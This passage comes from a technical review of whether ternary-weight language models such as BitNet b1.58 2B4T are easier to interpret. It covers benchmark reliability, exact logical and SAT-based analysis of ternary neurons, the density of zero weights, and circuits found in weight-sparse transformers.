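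The same experiments give evidence about whether a converted model keeps its original mechanisms. Liu and colleagues measured the total absolute change in a model's weights as a percentage of their total original absolute value. It was 10–20% for conversions to 3 or 4 bits, and about 40% for 2 bits or fewer. They hypothesise that training at 3 bits and above only compensates for rounding, by moving weights between neighbouring permitted values. At 2 bits and below, they think training reconstructs the network and forms new representations. If so, a ternary version of Llama 3 might work quite differently from the original.

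The 40% figure is weak evidence for reconstruction:

- **It is far from a fresh start.** Two unrelated matrices of normally distributed weights with the same spread would differ by about 141% on this measure.
- **Rounding alone could produce it.** The published formula doesn't specify whether the final weights are latent or rounded. If they are rounded, applying the BitNet rule once to normally distributed weights, with no further training, already changes them by about 45%.
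- **The training differed.** In the main experiments, models at 2 bits and below trained for three times as many steps as the others, with twice the initial learning rate, so their weights had more opportunity to move.
- **Movement need not change the wiring.** Shrinking every latent weight by 40% would give the same figure, but under the BitNet rule it would leave every ternary weight unchanged.

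A direct test would be to look for the same features and circuits in the model before and after conversion. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the converted model inherited them from the original.

*BitNet Distillation* shows that a model tuned for a single task can lose almost no quality in conversion. Wu and colleagues converted Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights for three text-classification tasks and one summarisation task. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the 4-billion version scored 91.4% and its full-precision counterpart 91.5%. Direct conversion without the extra training steps gave 76.1%, and this loss grew slightly with model size. However, a model tuned to classify sentences may need only a small part of the original's abilities, so these results are weak evidence about general ability. The full method also trains the converted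 model to imitate the original's attention patterns, so those patterns are especially likely to survive.

CAT-Q makes its much larger versions of Qwen3 by rounding the weights after training. However accurate these models are, researchers can use them to study which mechanisms survive rounding, but not which ones ternary training would produce.

### Binary weights and below

Binary models, which lack the zero, lose more accuracy than ternary ones. Liu and colleagues' binary conversion of Llama 3 8B has a perplexity of 9.5, compared with 8.6 for the ternary one. PrismML's binary version of its 27-billion-weight model averages 76.1, 4.4 points below the ternary version and 9.0 below full precision. Cruder post-training methods fail badly at this precision. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) lists a perplexity of 104 for a 3-billion-weight Llama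 3 model after BiLLM, a method that uses about 1.08 bits per weight. Sub-binary models average less than one bit per weight, too little to store an independent sign for each one. Their weights must share information, for instance through a common code for a group, so an analyst could no longer treat each stored value as a separate connection.

### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

**Weak baselines** are the main objection to the claim that ternary models match full-precision ones. Liu and colleagues point out that the 16-bit models in the 2024 BitNet comparison were below current standards. Their 600-million-weight ternary model, converted from Meta's MobileLLM, averages 58.7% on six tasks, compared with 57.5% for the 2024 ternary model with 3 billion weights and 58.2% for the largest TriLM, with 3.9 billion. The full-precision MobileLLM with 600 million weights averages 61.7%, so the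 small ternary model's advantage comes mostly from the model it was converted from. A good training recipe can evidently matter more than a fivefold difference in size, and a ternary model can match a full-precision one because both were trained with the same weak recipe.

The amount of training text per weight matters for a similar reason. A model that has seen little text may not have used the full capacity of its weights, so restricting them would reduce quality only slightly. The settings of the 2023 BitNet experiments imply about 10 billion training tokens, or fewer than two per weight for the 6.7-billion-weight model. The 2024 comparison used about 33 tokens per weight at its largest matched size. The best evidence that parity can persist with more training text is the comparison with StableLM-3B, at nearly 700 tokens per weight. BitNet b1.58 2B4T was trained on about 1,900 tokens per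 ternary weight, but it has no matching full-precision model for comparison.

Ternary weights might also limit how much knowledge a model can store. Each can hold at most 1.585 bits, which matters only if full-precision training stores more useful information than that per weight. Some of the scores fit such a limit. Ternary Bonsai's error rate on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, is 12.0%, nearly double the full-precision model's 6.6%. The 8-billion-weight BitCPM-CANN loses 7.3 points on the same test but only 1.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. However, it also loses 5.8 points on GSM8K, which depends more on calculation than on recall. BitNet's low score on TriviaQA may reflect its training data, since SmolLM2 does much better and was trained on nearly three times as many tokens.

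None of these benchmarks measures knowledge per weight. To do that, researchers would have to train matched models on a known set of facts and count how many each could recall.

Percentages of performance "retained" can also make losses look smaller than they are. OpenBMB reports 95.7% for its 8-billion-weight model, calculated from raw scores. But guessing gives 25% on a four-choice test such as MMLU-Redux, and the ternary model keeps 86% of the full-precision model's advantage over guessing.

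Developers ran most of these tests on their own models, and the tests can miss whole areas of ability. One user on the model-hosting site Hugging Face reported that Ternary Bonsai 27B's Russian was severely degraded and slipped into English. This is an anecdote, but a set of mostly English benchmarks could easily miss such a problem.

All these models are also much less capable than the strongest AI systems of late 2026. Ternary Bonsai 27B can solve hard competition mathematics, but PrismML warns that it is not yet strong at long coding tasks that require editing many files, running tests and fixing its own mistakes. Interpretability researchers studying how the most capable agents plan or deceive would need other models.

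### Which models to study

Several ternary models handle language, mathematics and code well enough to contain mechanisms worth explaining. There is also evidence that ternary weights don't reduce quality in models with up to about 3 billion weights, but not in the larger models that have direct full-precision counterparts.

| Model | Weights | How it became ternary | What it could help to test |
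|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 2 billion | Native training | Features and circuits that form under ternary constraints |
| TriLM suite | 99 million to 3.9 billion | Native training | How interpretability changes with size |
| BitCPM-CANN | 0.5 to 8 billion | Training with rounding, starting point not stated | Differences from MiniCPM4 models of the same size |
| Maple-Preview | 20 billion, 1 billion active | Not stated | Reasoning in a ternary mixture of experts |
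| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 27 billion | Derived from Qwen3.6-27B, method not stated | Whether interpretability tools work on a capable ternary model |
| *BitNet Distillation* models | 0.6 to 4 billion | Conversion for single tasks | Which mechanisms survive conversion |
| CAT-Q Qwen3 | Up to 235 billion | Post-training rounding | Which mechanisms survive rounding |

BitNet b1.58 2B4T is the best place to start. It is natively trained, performs well for its size, and has only one scale per matrix. Microsoft has released it under the MIT licence. BitCPM-CANN is the most convenient family for comparisons. Its ternary values come in ordinary floating-point files, so standard analysis software can load them without special code, and OpenBMB's *BitCPM4-CANN-0.5B-unquantized* contains the latent weights of the smallest model. But if its training began from MiniCPM4, the similarities between the two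 families could be inherited. The TriLM models avoid that problem, and the project behind them, Spectra, also studied 16-bit models, but they are much weaker than BitNet b1.58 2B4T. A clean test at that model's level of quality would require training a full-precision version on the same four trillion tokens.

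## Analysing a ternary neuron exactly as logic

The second premise is that an analyst can describe a ternary neuron exactly. This is easiest to check on a threshold neuron, which takes inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1, or "fires", when their weighted sum reaches a fixed threshold, and outputs 0 otherwise. Am8ryllis's proposal to reduce a language model to logic relied on such neurons. The neurons in BitNet b1.58 2B4T are more complicated, so the threshold neuron is the best case for the premise.

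### A neuron written as a rule

Take a neuron with five inputs, a to e, whose weights are +1, +1, -1, 0 and +1 and whose threshold is 2. It fires when a + b - c + e is at least 2. The input d has weight 0 and makes no difference, which leaves 16 combinations of the other four. The neuron fires on five of them:

| a | b | c | e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
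| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron fires when at least two of a, b and e are on if c is off, or when all three are on if c is on. Because "not c" equals 1 - c, we can also write the condition as a + b + e + (not c) ≥ 3. The neuron therefore fires when at least three of these four statements are true: a is on, b is on, e is on, c is off.

Every ternary threshold neuron reduces in this way to a count of true statements. A weight of +1 contributes the statement that its input is on. A weight of -1 contributes the statement that its input is off, and also raises the threshold by one. All the statements count equally, so the neuron's output depends only on how many are true.

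Full-precision neurons can follow equally simple rules, but the rules are harder to see from their weights. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that fires when 1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C is at least 0.52. On all eight input patterns, it behaves exactly like the ternary neuron A + B - C ≥ 1. Eight patterns can be checked by hand, but a neuron with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one.

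### Why small integers keep the analysis short

A decision diagram is a flowchart that represents the neuron without listing every input pattern. It checks the inputs one at a time, in a fixed order, and ends at "fires" or "does not fire". Once the diagram is built, a computer can quickly count the firing patterns or find the fewest input changes that would flip the output.

Two paths through the flowchart can merge if they reach the same partial sum after the same number of inputs, because the rest of the calculation depends only on that sum. Without merging, the flowchart would double in width at every input. After i inputs with non-zero ternary weights, the partial sum is one of at most i + 1 consecutive integers, so a neuron with n such inputs needs at most 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 nodes. For 100 inputs, that is 5,050. The example neuron needs at most 10, and dropping the nodes where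 the outcome is already certain leaves six.

Other weights can prevent this merging. Suppose a neuron has eight inputs with weights 1, 2, 4, 8, -1, -2, -4 and -8, and fires when the sum is at least 0. This neuron compares two four-bit numbers. After the first four inputs, the partial sum can take 16 values, and each one sets a different condition on the remaining inputs, so no paths have merged by that point. A neuron of this type with 100 inputs would need about 10¹⁵ nodes at the halfway point.

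Reading the inputs in a better order would shrink this diagram, but there is probably no such fix for every neuron. Shi and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast method. They give an upper limit on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes for arbitrary weights. For integer weights, the limit is on the order of nW, where W is the sum of the absolute weights and threshold. With ternary weights, W is at most about 2n, which gives the quadratic growth above.

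### Small networks compiled whole

Shi and colleagues also compiled entire networks that distinguish handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks had two small convolutional layers (which apply the same few weights across the image) and one output neuron. Their weights were real numbers, so binary activations made this possible without ternary weights.

The researchers converted a network that distinguished images of 0 from images of 1 with 98.7% accuracy into a diagram of 5,900 nodes, covering all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. They used it to find three white pixels that guarantee the answer "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. When they filled in the rest to look like a 1, the network still classified the image as a 0. The diagram also showed that the output never depends on one of the filters in the second layer.

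Two other networks distinguished the digit 1 from the digit 2 with accuracies of 98.2% and 96.9%. Averaged over all possible images, it took 11.8 pixel flips to change the first network's answer and 3.6 to change the second's. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown most of this difference.

### Verifying larger networks one question at a time

Building a compiled diagram takes a lot of computation because it can be used to answer many questions about a network. Verification deals with one question at a time, such as whether any change to an image within a given limit would alter its classification. A SAT solver either finds such a change or proves that none exists. Most verification work concerns binarized networks, whose weights and activations are both binary.

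*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact translation of a deep network into a logical formula. The networks had about 500 hidden neurons, and the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. When each pixel could change by one grey level, the solver settled 180 of 200 questions about handwritten digits within its five-minute limit, taking 77 seconds on average. On a harder set of digits with photographs behind them, the best method proved 138 of 200 images safe from changes of one grey level, but only four safe from changes of five.

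In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) allowed zeros, so their networks had ternary weights and binary activations. They also built a solver that handles each neuron's count directly instead of translating it into many clauses. Their results show that ternary weights alone do not make a network easy to verify. They compared two ways of producing zeros in a small digit classifier. One sets weights below a threshold to zero, much as BitNet does. The other, BinMask, learns separately which weights to remove.

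| | Threshold rounding | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights overall | 81% | 84% |
| Zero weights in each layer | 16%, 40%, 84%, 36% | 91%, 90%, 83%, 92% |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Average solving time | 756 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Longest solving time | 1 hour (the limit) | 0.007 seconds |

Both networks are ternary, with similar accuracy and a similar share of zeros, but one took hundreds of thousands of times longer to verify. Jia and Rinard attribute this to the convolutional layers, which use each weight at many positions in the image, so a nonzero weight in those layers adds much more work. On colour photographs the gap was smaller, with verification taking 0.267 seconds for one network and 0.003 seconds for the other.

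For larger networks, they also had to train the neurons to have low thresholds, so that a solver can determine a neuron's output from only a few active inputs. Training them this way cut the average solving time for a larger digit classifier from about 2,440 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On colour photographs, accuracy fell from 54% to 35%.

With these methods, Jia and Rinard verified their larger photograph classifier in 0.18 seconds per image, compared with 422 seconds for a full-precision network of the same design. The full-precision network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 43% against 35%. Judging by its layer sizes, the ternary network has about 62,000 neurons and 2.5 million weights, around 90% of them zero. It may still be the largest ternary network verified exactly, but BitNet b1.58 2B4T has over 800 times as many ternary weights.

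More recent work has concentrated on making the answers trustworthy. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver whose proofs a separate program can check. It produced certified answers to 99% of their test questions of this kind, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug in the solver. They report that earlier solvers with built-in support for counting can handle thousands of neurons, while standard ones are limited to hundreds.

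Language models like BitNet also contain full-precision parts. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended an existing verifier to networks that combine binarized and full-precision components. Verifying such mixed networks is therefore possible in principle, but the size of language models is the main difficulty.

### Do the hardness results apply to ternary weights?

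*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proved that verifying quantized networks can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but unlimited time. Researchers believe some PSPACE-hard problems are harder than anything in NP. The result might suggest that quantization makes verification harder.

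However, the proof packs an entire truth table into one number, whose width in bits grows exponentially with the size of the original problem. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification is only NP-complete when the width of the network's numbers is fixed, which makes it as hard as for ideal full-precision networks. The PSPACE result therefore does not apply to a ternary network with 8-bit activations.

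Reachability is NP-hard for networks with ternary weights. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove this for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Choosing +1 and -1 gives the ternary case. They also prove NP-hardness for binary weights.

Threshold neurons have the same problem, as a short construction shows. The condition "x or not y or z" can be written as a single ternary neuron that fires when x - y + z ≥ 0. Given a list of such conditions, we can build one neuron for each and add a final neuron that fires only when all the others do. The final neuron can fire exactly when all the conditions can hold together, and deciding whether they can is a standard NP-hard problem.

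Finding circuits raises a similar difficulty. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on finding circuits with provable guarantees, cites a 2025 paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. Another construction shows that ternary weights don't make the smallest circuit easy to find. The network has one input for each town in a region and one hidden neuron for each possible fire station. Each hidden neuron fires for any town its station can reach, and the output fires if any hidden neuron does. All the weights are 0 or +1. The smallest set of hidden neurons that keeps the output firing for every town corresponds to the smallest set of stations that covers the region. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which is also NP-hard.

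These results show that ternary weights do not guarantee a fast analysis. The results concern the worst case, however, and trained networks can be much easier to analyse, as Jia and Rinard's solving times show.

### A BitNet layer in logic gates

At the hardware level, the logical view of a ternary matrix is accurate. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip for BitNet models that stores the ternary weights permanently in its circuits. When the chip reads a weight, one comparator checks whether it is zero and, if so, switches off the accumulator (the circuit that keeps a running total) for that step. A second comparator selects addition or subtraction. A tree of adders then combines the totals. But softmax, activation functions and the rounding of activations run on a separate floating-point processor.

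To estimate the size of this logic, suppose 1,500 of the 2,560 weights in each row are non-zero. Adding that many 8-bit numbers in a tree takes about nine one-bit adders per connection, or 45 gates. If the same share of weights is non-zero throughout the model, its ternary matrices need roughly 55 billion gates for each token. By comparison, the largest formula that Narodytska and colleagues gave their solver had 12 million clauses.

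A single neuron is more manageable. Each MLP neuron in BitNet b1.58 2B4T can output a non-zero value only if its gate sum is positive. The inputs are whole numbers from -127 to 127, and the matrix and token scales don't affect the sum's sign because both are positive. With 1,500 non-zero weights, the gate sum can take 381,001 values. A decision diagram for whether it is positive needs about 143 million nodes, each with up to 255 branches. If the inputs were 0 or 1 and the threshold lay in the middle of the range, the diagram would need about 560,000 nodes.

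A diagram of the neuron's full output would also have to track its second sum, the "up" sum. The two sums can have up to 145 billion combinations of values.

A computer could analyse the gate, but the result might not be very informative. The neuron has no bias, so reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the sum. Slightly under half of all possible input vectors therefore make the gate positive, whatever the weights are. An analyst needs to know which vectors occur when the model processes real text, which depends on the earlier layers.

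### Why the layers do not combine

The partial-sum method works because a single number summarises all the inputs processed so far. Suppose a neuron in the second layer of a threshold network depends on ten first-layer neurons that share the same 100 inputs. Two paths in the diagram can then merge only if all ten partial sums match. One neuron has at most 101 partial sums, but ten neurons can have up to 101¹⁰ combinations of them, about 10²⁰. In BitNet b1.58 2B4T, 6,912 neurons in each layer share the same inputs, and the next matrix mixes their outputs.

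Rounding the activations also makes the channels depend on one another. In the earlier example, (3, 5, -2, 4) became (76, 127, -51, 102). If the second value rises to 10, the result is (38, 127, -25, 51). The other three channels have the same values as before going into the rounding, but the ternary matrix receives different numbers from them. Normalisation, which comes before the rounding, has a similar effect.

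Attention then multiplies activations by one another and passes the scores through softmax, so the number of tokens matters too. There are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts. Every step is still a finite calculation on a computer, so a logical description of the whole model exists, but no known method simplifies it enough to answer general questions about the model's behaviour.

### Would 4-bit weights do as well?

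Most of the benefit described so far comes from the weights being small integers, which 4-bit weights are too. If they range from -7 to 7, a threshold neuron with n inputs has at most 7n + 1 distinct partial sums, so its decision diagram is at most about seven times as large as a ternary one. The diagram still grows with the square of n. Using 4-bit weights can also preserve more of a model's quality than using ternary ones, as the Qwen3.6-27B comparison showed.

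Shi and colleagues tested the effect of precision by training single neurons with 256 inputs to classify numerals. The neurons told 0 from 1 with about 97.8% accuracy when the weights had one digit of precision, and 98.6% when they had two. The diagrams grew exponentially with each further digit, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. High precision added little accuracy, but keeping the diagrams small enough to build didn't require ternary weights.

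Henzinger and colleagues likewise verified a 6-bit image classifier with 52,650 parameters. They settled all 99 questions about the smallest pixel changes and 54 of 97 about the largest. They also cite an earlier finding that removing one bit from every number halved the solving time on average. This suggests that solving time rises gradually with each extra bit, with no sudden jump once weights are no longer ternary.

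Ternary weights have two advantages of their own. They need no multiplication, and they turn a threshold neuron into a count in which every connected input matters equally. With 4-bit weights, one input may matter seven times as much as another.

The number of scales can matter more than the number of bits. If each group of 128 weights has its own scale, as in Ternary Bonsai 27B, partial sums from different groups are no longer integer multiples of the same scale, and far fewer of them coincide. A 4-bit model with one scale per matrix could therefore be easier to analyse this way than a ternary model with many.

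### Proving a property and understanding a mechanism

Verification can show that a network has a property without explaining how. When a SAT solver proves that no small change to an image will alter its classification, the proof may be a very long list of eliminated cases. It doesn't identify which features the neurons represent or explain why the classification is correct. Yang and colleagues use a program to check their proofs, so the answers are reliable whether or not a person can follow the proofs.

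Shi and colleagues' diagrams come closer to an explanation. The three decisive pixels show that the network can classify an image as a 0 without detecting a round shape. But the compiled diagram combines all the neurons into one function, so it describes the network's behaviour better than it describes the steps that produce that behaviour.

Verification also needs a precise statement of the property being checked. Sälzer and Lange point out that simple inequalities on the pixels of an X-ray cannot express "the picture shows a bone with a hairline fracture". Properties of language models, such as whether an answer is honest, are at least as hard to state precisely. Someone would first have to find out how the model represents honesty, which is itself an interpretability problem.

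Exact logic is more likely to help once an analyst has isolated a small circuit and knows what its inputs mean. The rule "at least three of these four statements are true" is informative if the statements are about quotation marks or verb tenses, but a similar rule over 1,500 statements about channels with mixed meanings is not.

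## Whether zero weights leave a readable wiring diagram

The third premise is that zero weights leave fewer connections to trace. How much this helps depends on how many weights are zero and whether training zeroed connections that didn't matter.

### How many weights are zero

Georganas and colleagues measured the zero density, the share of ternary weights that are zero, in 29 ternary language models. The density ranges from 29.7% to 51.5% and is 42.2% in BitNet b1.58 2B4T.

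| Family | How it became ternary | Models | Zero density |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Native training | 1 | 42.2% |
| TriLM | Native training | 9 | 38.7–41.0% |
| BitCPM-CANN | Training with rounding | 4 | 37.7–39.3% |
| Maple | Not stated | 1 | 40.7% |
| ParetoQ | Conversion | 5 | 41.1–47.1% |
| Ternary Bonsai | Derived from Qwen models, method not stated | 4 | 29.7–39.9% |
| CAT-Q Qwen3 | Post-training rounding | 5 | 32.9–51.5% |

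CAT-Q Qwen3-1.7B has the highest share of zeros and Ternary Bonsai 27B the lowest. Developers derived both from full-precision Qwen models. The shares for BitNet, TriLM and BitCPM-CANN are within five percentage points of one another. Georganas and colleagues describe BitCPM-CANN as trained from scratch, but OpenBMB's model card leaves this open. Model size has no consistent effect. Larger TriLM models have a slightly lower share of zeros than smaller ones, while larger ParetoQ models have a higher share.

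### What the rounding rule produces by itself

BitNet sets a weight to zero when the absolute value of its latent weight is below half the mean absolute latent weight, so we can calculate how many weights will be zero from the distribution of latent weights, without knowing what the model has learned.

If the latent weights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The threshold is half that, or about 0.40σ, and about 31% of the weights lie within that distance of zero. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the share is 1 - e^(-1/2), or about 39%. For a uniform distribution centred on zero, it is 25%.

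A matrix of Gaussian random numbers would therefore be 31% zeros before any training. BitNet b1.58 2B4T has only 11 percentage points more zeros than this, and 3 more than Laplace-distributed weights would give. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports 28.4–29.1% zeros in six very small ternary models, which is below the Gaussian figure. A zero density of around 40% is therefore weak evidence that training identified 40% of the connections as unnecessary.

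The density also depends on the threshold a developer chooses. In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) trained a 132-million-parameter model with a threshold of half the standard deviation, which would give 38% zeros for Gaussian weights and 51% for Laplace ones. They measured 60–62% zeros in the middle layers and 45–55% in the early and late ones. But the model predicted text less well than a full-precision model of the same design, with a perplexity of 58.4 compared with 28.3.

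The positions of the zeros could be meaningful even if their number is not. The small exclusive-or network described earlier gave zero weight to the two inputs that were pure noise, and those zeros show which inputs the network ignores. In a language model, such zeros are mixed with others that come from latent weights that happened to land slightly below the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that the second kind becomes less common during training. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026), from Microsoft and two Chinese universities, tracked the share of latent weights below half the mean. This share fell as a ternary model trained, while a 16-bit model kept a large concentration near zero. By the end, the ternary model's latent weights had formed three clusters, one around zero and one on each side. Fewer weights near the threshold would mean fewer accidental zeros. But the tracked share is also the share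 of weights that become zero, so the ternary model was losing zeros over this period. That trend fits poorly with the paper's description of BitNet as converging naturally to a highly sparse form.

The rounding rule allows a much higher proportion of zeros. If one latent weight in a thousand were large and the rest were almost zero, nearly all of them would fall below half the mean and round to zero. But the loss in ordinary ternary training has no term that rewards a zero over a +1 or -1.

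### How many connections remain

In BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a row of 2,560 weights has about 1,480 nonzero weights on average, each of which is a connection. An MLP neuron has two such rows, the gate row and the "up" row, and writes its output to about 1,480 channels of the residual stream, so it has about 4,440 connections in total.

The number of routes through a layer is just as important for tracing a computation. An MLP neuron links one channel of the residual stream to another if either of its input rows has a nonzero weight for the first channel and its output weight for the second is also nonzero. The table gives the average number of the 6,912 neurons in each layer that would link a given pair of channels if the zeros were scattered at random.

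| Zero density | Connections per row | Neurons linking a pair of channels | Entropy per weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.2% (BitNet b1.58 2B4T) | 1,480 | 3,285 | 1.56 |
| 51.5% (highest of the 29 models) | 1,242 | 2,465 | 1.48 |
| 75% | 640 | 756 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 256 | 131 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 26 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 2.6 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

BitNet's weights are dense enough that every channel can affect every other through thousands of neurons in a single layer. Most pairs of channels become disconnected only when more than 99% of the weights are zero.

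The last column shows how unpredictable the wiring is. Entropy is the smallest average number of bits per weight that could record the matrix, given how common each value is. If z is the zero density and the two signs are equally common, it equals

-z log₂ z - (1 - z) log₂((1 - z)/2)

A ternary weight carries at most 1.585 bits of information on average, when all three values are equally common. In BitNet, 42% of the weights are zero, which lowers this by less than 2%. If only one weight in a thousand were non-zero, the average would be about 0.012 bits, and recording the model's 2.08 billion ternary weights would take about 26 million bits instead of 3.2 billion.

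*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports an entropy of 1.5821 bits per weight for a ternary conversion of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which implies that about 30% or 36% of its weights are zero. The measurement was a check that the model is fully ternary, but it also means that the weights, considered one at a time, are almost as random as ternary weights can be. Entropy calculated this way does not capture larger regularities, such as rows that resemble each other, which a real explanation would rely on.

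Ternary rounding also removes the differences in size among nonzero weights. In a matrix of Gaussian weights, the largest 10% account for 44% of the total squared weight, so an analyst can start with them. In a ternary matrix with 42% zeros, any 10% of the weights account for at most 17%. The channel gains in normalisation restore some differences between inputs, but each input's gain is the same for every neuron in the layer.

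*Sparse-BitNet* forced extra zeros on a ternary model during training by removing the two lowest-ranked weights in every group of eight. Ranking the weights by latent size gave a perplexity of 26.31. Ranking them by ternary value, which leaves most of them tied, gave a worse perplexity of 32.23, partly because the choice of which weights to remove kept changing. An analyst ranking the connections of a ternary model may therefore do better with the latent weights.

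### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

The best evidence that missing connections make a model easier to interpret comes from the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Those nonzero weights have full precision, so any gain in interpretability comes from sparsity, not ternary values.

Most of these models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and the team trained them on synthetic Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps a set number of the largest weights in every matrix and zeroes the rest. BitNet's rule, by contrast, doesn't set how many weights stay nonzero. The researchers start with dense matrices and steadily lower the number of weights kept over the first half of training. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if it grows large enough.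 The embeddings and biases are also sparse.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers attach an on-off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation. The researchers then train the switches, with the model's weights fixed, to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes small. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

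Each of the 20 tasks offers two possible continuations. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=". In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two. The sixteenfold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models is an average over these tasks. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when the team removed only the nodes in its circuit.

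### The string-closing circuit

The clearest example is the circuit that decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. **The first MLP layer recognises the opening quote.** Six edges run into and out of two neurons. Together they produce two signals in the residual stream. One is positive after either kind of opening quote. The other is positive after a double quote and negative after a single one.
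2. **An attention head in layer 10 reads both signals.** One edge carries the first signal to the head's key, which marks where the opening quote is. Another carries the second signal to its value, which holds the type of quote.
3. **The head copies the type to the current position.** The query there is a constant positive number, so it needs no edge in the circuit. The head attends to the opening quote, and the ninth edge writes the quote's type back to the residual stream. A positive result favours a double quote and a negative one a single quote.

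The two neurons and the head's query-key and value channels have 41 edges in the whole model, and the circuit uses nine of them. An analyst could realistically check the other 32. A single MLP neuron in BitNet b1.58 2B4T has about a hundred times as many connections as these components combined.

More complex tasks gave less tidy results. The circuit for counting brackets uses six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the model, even after Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand. They doubted that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. Some nodes also had other roles on ordinary code, and replacing circuit activations with just two values worked for only some tasks.

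The bracket circuit detects nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model, with nothing removed, did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake in the complete model is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count.

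### Do small circuits describe the whole model?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. But the pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour that the model doesn't have. Drori defined a nonsense task in which "is" should follow a male name and "when" a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy on it, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun.

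A second test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. Drori pruned the model on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by detecting the second name's gender and outputting the opposite pronoun. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, because they relied on this shortcut, which the full model didn't use.

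One cause is that pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation then magnifies whatever is left, so a few nodes that originally had little influence can determine the answer. Freezing the normalisation made the circuits much larger. BitNet normalises the input to every ternary matrix, so the same could happen there. Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. This criticism applies to the pruning method and does not show that weight-sparse training fails, but it does make the sixteenfold figure less reliable than the string-closing and bracket circuits, which the researchers checked by hand.

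Comparing circuits between two models is harder still. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. In these models, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the weights were zero. This range includes the proportions found in ternary models, but the nonzero weights were again full precision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ten most important attention heads in the dense and 75% sparse models overlapped by 0.67 on tasks both models solved. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap dropped to 0.03 when the researchers broke the ties at random. The overlap for groups of connections was 0.16, about what chance would give. Anyone who claims that a ternary model shares circuits with its full-precision counterpart would have to rule out similar artefacts.

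### Which kind of sparsity helps, and what it costs

The weight-sparse models differ from ordinary ones in more than their weights. Gao and colleagues also forced three quarters of the activations at each node location to zero, used small attention heads, and added a dense table of common word pairs so that the sparse weights didn't have to store them. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but too much made it worse.

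Sparse activations can make neurons easier to read even when the weights are dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Short descriptions written by a language model predicted when a neuron would be active with 87% accuracy, against 61% in a dense model with the same loss. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction, but this doesn't show that the wiring between them was simple, because it counts neurons and not edges.

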